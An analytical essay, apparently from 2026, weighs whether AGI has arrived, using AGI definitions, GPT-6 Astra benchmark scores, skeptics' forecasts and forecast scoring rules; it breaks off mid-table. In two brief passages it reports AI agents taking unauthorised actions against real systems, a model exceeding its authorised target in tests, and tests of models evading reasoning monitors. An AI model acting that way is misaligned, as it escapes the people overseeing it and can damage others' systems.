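A single "unified" system has to do all four. Aguirre explained that it should be integrated enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, or to report on its progress while it plays a video game. This excludes a chatbot that uses a separate program to play the game.

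By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought only the game was left. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

That count is generous. It uses three different models, but the question requires a single model. A later model can presumably do whatever an earlier one could, but somebody still has to show it. GPT-3 also scored below 80% on Winogrande, the harder collection of schemas that Aguirre gave as an example. And a company that trains a model on much of the internet will struggle to prove that the text included fewer than ten SAT exams.

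The Turing test is also open to dispute. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which students and online volunteers judged five-minute rounds, but Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that such judges make this the hardest of the four conditions, because no one is working against the AI in the other three. AI companies also have little reason to build a product that convincingly denies being a machine, so the condition could stay unmet long after it became easy to meet.

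*Montezuma's Revenge* is notorious among AI researchers for giving little feedback. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring a single point, so a program that learns by trying random actions almost never gets a reward to learn from. In 2015 DeepMind's game-playing program did well at many Atari games but scored nothing at this one. Specialised programs have since beaten it, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and couldn't hold a conversation about the game. Mollick found no general model that had learned the game within that limit. Companies gain little by training a model to play a forty-year-old game, so the delay is weak evidence that the game is difficult for such a model.

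In the play-money betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the same two obstacles, *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule. When that market opened, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. By the end of October 2025, it had moved to 17 October 2027.

The question was still open in mid-2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. About 1,800 people had made forecasts, and half of the probability fell between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median was only six weeks earlier than it had been the previous October. Over the same months, the median for a stricter question, which includes a complicated manual task for a robot, moved from June 2033 to 8 November 2030, so forecasters had evidently become much more optimistic about AI in general. The weak question's median probably moved so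 little because resolving it now depended less on general progress in AI than on whether somebody would run the tests.

Critics can't use this checklist to say that AGI has arrived, because one item is missing. But defenders of the skeptics can't rely much on that item, finding a way around 24 rooms in an Atari game, since it is surely not what Brooks meant by human-level AI in 2014.

### September 2026

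OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed his remarks at the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

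He did not say which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him from the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A reporter had asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, which would once have had legal consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. Brockman replied that the contract no longer depended on the term.

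Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and had 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents, which is not part of any definition in the table above.

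Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Three days earlier, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he had called the model impressive and a probable advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for years. But he did not accept its success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, as proof of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, did not claim that Astra was AGI either.

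Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected other replies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, said he would be amazed if Astra matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that defeated it but not an eight-year-old. He may well be right, but "all" is a much higher standard than the "most" in OpenAI's charter, so Brockman and Walsh could both be correct by their own definitions.

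Goertzel had also tried Astra, and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a weaker argument against AGI than it sounds, because a machine that could do everything an accomplished researcher like Goertzel does, only faster, would satisfy nearly every definition in the table. He was presumably talking about the narrower set of jobs he had given it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the way such models learn, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

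Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, took a different position from all of them. She did not think that Astra was AGI because, in her view, no definition is stable enough to support that judgment. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and its other description of AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans or at what. If she is right, nobody can say whether the skeptics' forecasts have failed.

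### Who moved the goalposts?

Skeptics accuse companies of lowering the standard for AGI so that they can announce success, and companies accuse skeptics of raising it whenever a machine gets close. Proving either charge requires evidence that the same person or organisation used two different standards, and adopted the second after the first had become inconvenient.

The complaint about skeptics is partly true of the field as a whole. Musser writes that researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart after computers mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. But the people who once thought chess required general intelligence were mostly not the ones who were unimpressed when Deep Blue won.

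There can also be a good reason to drop a test. According to Fletcher and Khan's summary, François Chollet, who devised the first ARC puzzles, argues that developers can produce skill at a task with enough data or narrow tuning, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns *new* skills. Chess was a proxy for general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed it was a bad one, since the machine could do nothing else. But anyone who discards every test as soon as a machine passes it makes their own view impossible to refute.

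There is little evidence against named skeptics. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post from the consulting firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the harder tasks in his bet with Brundage. The definition comes from the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*, but Marcus and Brundage had agreed on their ten tasks in 2024. So when Marcus pointed to those tasks in September 2026, he was returning to an older standard that both sides of the bet had accepted. Forrester has a stronger case when it says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and Marcus did choose the more demanding of two definitions he had endorsed.

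Brooks's position holds up fairly well. In 2014 he asked for a machine that understood the world directly, and in 2019 for one that could drive, both before the chatbots that critics now cite. His standard is very high and the way he grades himself gives him some leeway, but he did not raise the standard in response to ChatGPT.

The charge against companies is stronger. OpenAI's charter had a demanding definition of AGI, and Brockman did not try to show that Astra met it when he announced the "AGI era". Fletcher and Khan discuss leaked documents showing that, in between, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted another definition, which tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. That figure has almost nothing to do with intelligence, since a very useful narrow product could earn that much and a brilliant general one could lose money.

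Brockman treated AGI as something people would recognise in hindsight. This removed the bar rather than lowering it, because he offered no easier test for Astra to pass. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Siegler reasonably concluded that once nothing legal depended on the word, OpenAI was free to use it for marketing.

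Not everyone in industry has lowered the standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. His own standard is among the easiest to meet, and he works for a company that builds AI models. But he and Norvig published that standard in 2023 and he was still defending it in 2026, so he hasn't changed it to fit newer models.

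### Why definitions pull apart as the goal gets closer

The history fits better with the idea that AGI had a meaning, but that the differences between its definitions mattered less when it seemed far away, than with the idea that it never meant anything, as Altman's and Rebecca Johnson's remarks might suggest. Parents of a newborn can say that she will be grown up in about twenty years without deciding whether that means voting, driving, renting a car or supporting herself. When she is seventeen, the differences matter a great deal, and people may argue about whether she is an adult without concluding that the word was always empty.

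The same thing happened to AGI. People had disagreed about its definition since Gubrud and Goertzel, but this made no practical difference while no machine was close to meeting any of the definitions. In 2014 Brooks could say "centuries" and MIRI could argue with him without either settling whether AGI must be able to drive or only to write. AI then advanced much faster at writing, programming and mathematics than at physical work, which brought definitions that only cover work on a screen within reach, but not those that include physical work.

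The vagueness also has limits. Everyone agrees that Deep Blue was not AGI, and that a machine able to do every human job would be. If such a machine appeared in 2040, a prediction that AGI was 200 years away would be wrong under every definition in the table. The verdict now depends on the definition only because machines have met some definitions and not others.

Sarma and colleagues caution that definitions account for only part of the disagreement about timelines. People with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions. Brooks and his critics would still have disagreed to some extent if they had used the same definition.

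### The standard for a skeptic of 2014

It would be unfair to judge a remark from 2014 by a definition written later. That excludes OpenAI's charter, the Metaculus checklist, DeepMind's levels, the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Of the definitions that existed by then, Gubrud's was obscure and Nilsson's gives a percentage without setting a threshold for AGI.

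The best candidate is the HLMI of the 2013 survey, a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, because neither side can complain that its opponents invented the definition afterwards. Bostrom helped run the survey and used its results in *Superintelligence*, and MIRI quoted it in its reply to Brooks.

If AGI means machines that can do most jobs, it had probably not arrived by late 2026. If people can do only 37% of American jobs from home, software that replaced all those workers would still be doing well under half of all jobs, and the share is lower in poorer countries. Critics may be right that the skeptics did not expect software to get anywhere near that point so soon. That would mean the skeptics underestimated progress, but AGI could still be some way off.

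Even this standard doesn't fit every skeptic. Allen and Greaves were writing about the singularity, and Ng was talking about machines that turn evil. The 2013 definition is, if anything, less demanding than the AI in Brooks's essay, which had hands or tools that could outdo ours. A critic who judges him by a text-only definition is using one that his essay ruled out. But his defenders have to accept the 2013 definition too. If robots and software can do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, AGI will not have been centuries away, even if Walsh's eight-year-old can still do something that they can't.

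## What 2026 systems can do, set against what the skeptics said was missing

Nobody has tested one AI system on a representative sample of human jobs, so we can't check directly how close the best models come to the 2013 survey's standard. People argue instead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The 2026 benchmark results are uneven, a pattern known as "jaggedness". A single model can beat nearly every human expert at one kind of task and do poorly on another that most adults find easy.

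### Five scores for GPT-6 Astra

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society collected the public evidence on whether the model was AGI. It noted that researchers have never agreed on an empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had yet tested Astra on some of the abilities such tests might cover. Most of the scores it gathered were the developer's own, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also gives figures for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

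| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer programs | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

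With the lower figure for ARC-AGI-3, Astra's mean score is 66.7%, and its lowest is 41.4%, on AutomationBench. It passes four of the five tests if the pass mark is 50%, three if it is 60%, and only one if it is 75%. An enthusiast who says that Astra passes almost everything and a skeptic who says that it fails at most of the work in AutomationBench can therefore both be quoting this table accurately.

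The choice of tests affects the mean too. AGI Society also lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work done by typing commands to a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Adding these two scores lowers the mean to 64.1%, and there is no principled way to decide whether to include them.

The bigger problem with all of these averages is that the same percentage can represent very different levels of human ability on different tests. Almost everyone would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so 97.6% there is far beyond ordinary human ability. Ordinary people can play ARC-AGI-3, so a similar score there is closer to normal. The OSWorld figure covers only tasks that work without an internet connection and gives partial credit for unfinished ones. OpenAI's table has columns for six AI models but none for people, so readers can't tell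 whether an office worker would do better or worse than 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The numbers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, which puts it at 64.5%, at less than a third of the cost.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

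*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's test, in which a player enters a small, abstract game with no instructions and has to explore it, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, so a model can't do well just because it was trained on a lot of text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from two ways of connecting the model to the games. In the standard setup, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse them. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Memory evidently affected the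 scores more than the amount of reasoning per move did.

It isn't obvious which score is fair. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that people rely on notebooks, calculators and software, and asks why a machine should have to do without its tools. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which the standard setup partly prevents the model from doing. The higher score is therefore better for comparing Astra with people, and the lower one for comparing it with other companies' models.

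ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so it represents players who were somewhat better than typical.

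ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more trial and error than people, even once they could finish the games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that such results may come from either setup. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Sarma and colleagues write that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years, and it happened to ARC-AGI-3 in about five months.

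Not every recent model can do this. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55%. The games also follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people do at work.

### New mathematics and a test of robotics

Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this limit to 240, and according to OpenAI, Astra helped to bring it down to 186. The day after the model's release, Bauschard reported that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, saw invention as the main thing still missing from AI. The new limit doesn't settle whether he is right, because people chose the question, but it is hard to see how a model could help to beat the best human result without contributing some new ideas.

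Physical work is harder to judge. A benchmarking firm has released a preview of a robotics test that measures how well language models plan and act in the physical world. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Those scores are impressive for models that learned mostly from text, images and code. But the firm is still adding harder tasks, and a score of 79 doesn't mean that a robot could work unsupervised in a home kitchen.

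To measure how general an AI model is, researchers have to test its abilities separately and then decide how to combine the results. Fewer tests are needed for people, because those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at the rest. An employer can assume that an applicant with a doctorate in mathematics can read a clock, but can't make the same inference about an AI model that does well at mathematics.

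### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. To measure those abilities, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistics on which mental abilities correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

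Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten broad abilities from the theory, each counting for up to 10%, and defined a total of 100% as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
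| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for storing memories is the most important number in the table. This category includes tasks like remembering the name of somebody you met yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet the way a colleague explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 could handle a long document within one session but kept nothing from it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies, such as feeding the model its old conversations, "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another.

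Developers have since improved those remedies. OpenAI gave Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long programming jobs and search earlier parts of its work. This may be good enough for many practical purposes, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably still call it a contortion, because the model itself has not learned anything.

Their published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% doesn't measure the systems of late 2026. Some of GPT-5's gaps have certainly narrowed. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra had to do much the same thing throughout ARC-AGI-3. But guessing a new total from the outside would be unreliable, because the definition relies on people grading a long list of small tasks by hand, and a high score on a related benchmark doesn't show that a model can do all of them.

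The definition also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of sixteen in the psychological literature, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". This is a reasonable definition of a human-level *mind*, but a machine could score 100% on it and still be unable to do half of the jobs in the 2013 survey.

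### What critics of the total answered

Most of the criticism concerned how the scores were combined into a total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagined an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Under equal weighting, its speed earns nine points out of 100, and the total doesn't show that it forgets everything between sessions. Reynolds doubted that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent.

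Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned the objection into mathematics. An ordinary average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. To control how much it can do so, Fourati used a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them, and at −1 the harmonic mean. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The next table applies these means to GPT-5's ten abilities and to Astra's five benchmark scores, using the lower ARC-AGI-3 figure.

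| Rule | GPT-5, ten abilities | Astra, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 66.7% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 64.2% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 61.7% |
| Minimum | 0% | 41.4% |

(Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

The choice of mean hardly matters for Astra's five scores because none of them is near zero. It largely determines GPT-5's overall score because one of its ability scores is zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

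The stricter figures look more exact than they are. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny it is. If GPT-5 had scored 1% of the human level at storing memories instead of zero, a difference no user would have noticed, its geometric mean would have been about 39%.

Fourati also argued that 24% was realistic because two versions of GPT-5 had scored close to that, about 18% and 10%, on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. This argument looks weak now that Astra has scored 95.0% on the same puzzles, because that score doesn't show that Astra was 95% of the way to AGI.

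Strict rules also give absurd results for people. A blind mathematician has general intelligence but would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero overall under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or the minimum. But Reynolds and Fourati are right that some weaknesses can't be offset. An employee who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle in most jobs, however strong her other abilities were. To judge what work a machine can do, we need to know which abilities each job depends on, and no single average contains that information.

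Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a total score "could be misleading". For example, a system could score 90% overall and have no long-term memory. They recommended publishing the whole profile along with the score, advice that people ignore when they quote only the 57%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) assigns half of the total score to sensory and motor ability. A machine that reasoned perfectly but had no body could score no more than 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 100%. Brooks, who wanted manual skill as well as understanding, would presumably find the LAPITHS scoring closer to what he meant.

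### Brooks on categories

Brooks's 2014 Robohub essay gave technical reasons for expecting a long wait, and we can already check them. He wrote that a system trained to spot cats in pictures would not know how catness differs from dogness, or that the two are much more alike than either is to "salamanderness". He added that such a system couldn't explain how it knew something, what followed from it, when it applied, or what would follow if it were false.

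This was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2014 but a poor guide to where deep learning would lead. Any leading language model can now explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and discuss what would change for vets if cats laid eggs. Brooks had pointed to Cyc, a project that had spent twenty years writing out common sense by hand as millions of logical sentences. It had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world. Language models later learned much of this knowledge from ordinary text. GPT-4, released in 2023, got full marks for common sense in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which include questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

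ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence than the cat example, which a defender could dismiss as models only repeating what people have written, because nobody had written about its games. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact sets of rules, recording where objects were and what each action would do. In a separate trial that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is very close to knowing what a piece of knowledge implies and noticing when it is false.

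Brooks wrote that faster computers would not turn deep learning into human-level intelligence "by itself". He may have been right about that, because developers have added a good deal since 2014, including new network designs and training by trial and error. But he also thought that deep learning "doesn't help very much at all" with understanding categories, and it turned out to be the main technique for doing so.

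Parts of Brooks's complaint still stand. A model can always produce an explanation of how it reached an answer, but the explanation may not match what happened inside it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the models were instructed to evade monitoring. It attributed this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Brooks also asked for a "direct understanding of the world". In 2025, GPT-5 still handled descriptions of things much better than images of them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a score of zero for visual reasoning, which includes recognising a rotated shape. Newer models may well do better.

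Benchmarks can't refute Searle's view that no amount of correct behaviour shows real understanding. But if a machine can do everything that understanding would let it do, a lack of "real" understanding is no longer a reason to expect a long wait for machines that can do most jobs.

### Brooks on intent and hands

Brooks's second reason was that deep learning does not give a machine "intent", or any overarching goals or wants of its own. The evidence on this point is much less clear. On ARC-AGI-3, models have to work out the goal of each game, and they then pursue it through many steps. But the designers built those goals into the games, so finding one does not show that a model has goals of its own.

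In 2026 AI agents also repeatedly took actions nobody had authorised, some against real websites and computer systems. This is the strongest evidence against Brooks on intent, because the agents pursued intermediate goals nobody had given them. But most of those goals seem to have been ways to complete a task or improve a score. In one OpenAI test with a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If a new round of training can change behaviour this much, the earlier behaviour probably didn't come from the kind of settled desire Brooks had in mind. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and one test can't rule out the behaviour elsewhere.

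Brooks's claim about intent looks wrong if intent means choosing and pursuing subgoals over a long task. He may well still be right if it means caring about something when there is no task, which the usual benchmarks don't measure. A perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI wouldn't settle the question either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, praises that definition for fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't qualify by excelling at a favourable few. But it also notes that autonomous agency is not among the ten, and that the definition doesn't make clear whether answering when prompted is enough.

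Brooks did better on robots. He wrote that "no one is really trying" to connect a program with broad knowledge, such as IBM's quiz-winning Watson, to a machine like the Roomba, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. People are trying now, and Artificial Analysis has a benchmark for it. But Brooks also required "dexterous hands", and none of Astra's five scores measures whether a robot's hands could outdo a person's, which is a separate problem from planning what the robot should do. That part of his argument still stands, though more for lack of evidence against it than because anything has confirmed it.

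### Allen's complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's main argument, the complexity brake, was about science in general more than any particular technique. They believed that human-level software would require a deep understanding of cognition, and that each advance in that understanding makes further progress harder.

The claim about understanding holds up quite well. Neuroscientists still have no full account of how the brain produces thought. The people who train AI models know exactly how the training works, but they still can't say in detail why a model gives the answers it does. ARC Prize preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, but its staff could not read it.

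The assumed link between understanding intelligence and building it did not hold. Allen and Greaves had considered that engineers might build the equivalent of a mind from scratch, but expected them to run into the same difficulty. Instead, developers produced many of the abilities by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without first having a theory of how they worked. The complexity brake slowed the explanation of these abilities much more than their development. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, the opposite of what someone relying on the brake would have predicted.

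A more modest version of the argument still holds. Allen and Greaves also said that progress is irregular, and the profile from Hendrycks and colleagues supports them. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 in mathematics and seven in reasoning about new problems, but none in speed or in storing or retrieving long-term memories. If closing one of the remaining gaps requires a new idea, we can't use rapid progress elsewhere to predict when it will close. Developers also used enormously more computing power to achieve their gains. If each further step costs several times as much as the last, something like a brake may still appear, though the cause would be limited money and electricity.

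Allen and Greaves's prediction concerned the singularity and the year 2045, so it can't be judged yet, even though their main reason for it is now much weaker. A prediction can still come true after the reason given for it fails. Suppose a builder says a house won't be finished for two years because the timber is late. If the timber arrives next week, the house could still take two years because nobody can find a plumber. But people who believed him only because of the timber should now be less confident, and they can reasonably ask what else is delaying the work.

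Brooks's defenders can point out that AI systems still seem to lack dexterous hands, lasting memory and perhaps desires. But his essay also treated understanding categories as a major obstacle, and AI systems mostly overcame it within about a decade. He never explained why any of the other obstacles should take centuries.

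## Scoring a forecast before its deadline

A forecast that AGI is 200 years away can't have come true yet, but we can already assess how well it is doing. Someone who expects a long wait is nearly sure that the first twelve years will pass without AGI, and someone who expects a short wait is less sure. After those twelve years, we can check which of them gave a higher probability to what happened.

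To score an AGI forecast before its deadline, we need the probability the forecaster gave to AGI arriving by now. If the forecaster never gave one, we have to assume it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assigned a single median year to each of 95 old predictions, which was enough to show how widely the predictors disagreed, but not to score the predictions before their deadlines.

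### Two scoring rules

The older rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no event, the usual modern version is

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and *x* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Low scores are good. A perfect forecast gets 0, a confident mistake gets 1, and "50%" always gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared error for the "no" outcome, so his scores are twice as large.)

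The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln *p* if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

Higher scores are better under this rule, and the maximum is 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

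The Brier and log scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly any worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who gave it no chance gets minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters for people with long timelines, who give very small probabilities to AGI in the near future.

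Both rules are "strictly proper": forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, someone who thought rain 70% likely would expect to score 0.58 by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain. Under Brier's rule, the same forecaster would expect a worse score from claiming certainty.

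Brier's example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On his scale, where lower is better, the forecaster scored 0.19, while somebody who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet periods from dry ones. The arrival of AGI is only one event, so a good score on it could easily be luck.

### Refuted early, confirmed late

Suppose someone said at the end of 2014 that there would be no AGI for 200 years. The arrival of AGI at any time before the end of 2214 would refute the forecast, but nothing could confirm it until then. A forecast of AGI within ten years could be confirmed as soon as AGI arrived, but could not be refuted until the end of 2024. So as long as AGI has not arrived, the only timelines that have failed are those that were too short. When it does arrive, every forecast that it was still further away will fail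 at once. The number of failed forecasts on each side therefore depends more on when we count them than on which side forecasts better.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes the same problem with earthquakes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year forecasts for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. That looks like a mistake, but the forecasts run until 2038, so nobody can yet credit the survey for the places where it gave low probabilities and no earthquake has come.

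Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Whenever he checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster seemed to have given probabilities that were too low. He found the same effect in 2,018 settled questions on Metaculus. Including the 35 questions whose deadlines were still to come raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

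Lehmann's simplest remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, which would exclude the skeptics altogether. A better one is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. We can then score the years up to today without bias, because they are over whether or not the event happened. Where forecasters gave only one probability for the whole period, he suggests estimating the yearly ones by assuming, for example, that the yearly risk is constant.

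Early settlement can also distort what people forecast in the first place. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who is scored as soon as an event happens and who cares more about rewards that come soon. Let *P* be her honest probability that the event will happen, *e* the part of it that falls early, and *r* the extra weight she puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, her best report is

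(*P* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

If *P* is 30%, *e* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, she should report 36%. Metaculus forecasters do seem to overstate probabilities in this way. Among events they gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a scheduled date, such as elections, happened, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time before a deadline. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast. Impatience may not be the whole cause, since people might expect change too soon, but either way Metaculus dates for AGI are probably somewhat early.

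### Three invented forecasters

The following example is invented. At the end of 2014, three people forecast when AGI will arrive. Each assumes that the chance is the same every year, and their median waits are 200, 26 and 10 years. With a constant chance, the probability of still having no AGI after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the median wait. At the end of 2026, *t* is 12.

| Median wait | Yearly chance | Probability of no AGI by end of 2026 | Brier score if no AGI | Brier score if AGI | Log score if no AGI | Log score if AGI |
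|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.35% | 0.959 | 0.002 | 0.920 | −0.04 | −3.20 |
| 26 years | 2.6% | 0.726 | 0.075 | 0.527 | −0.32 | −1.30 |
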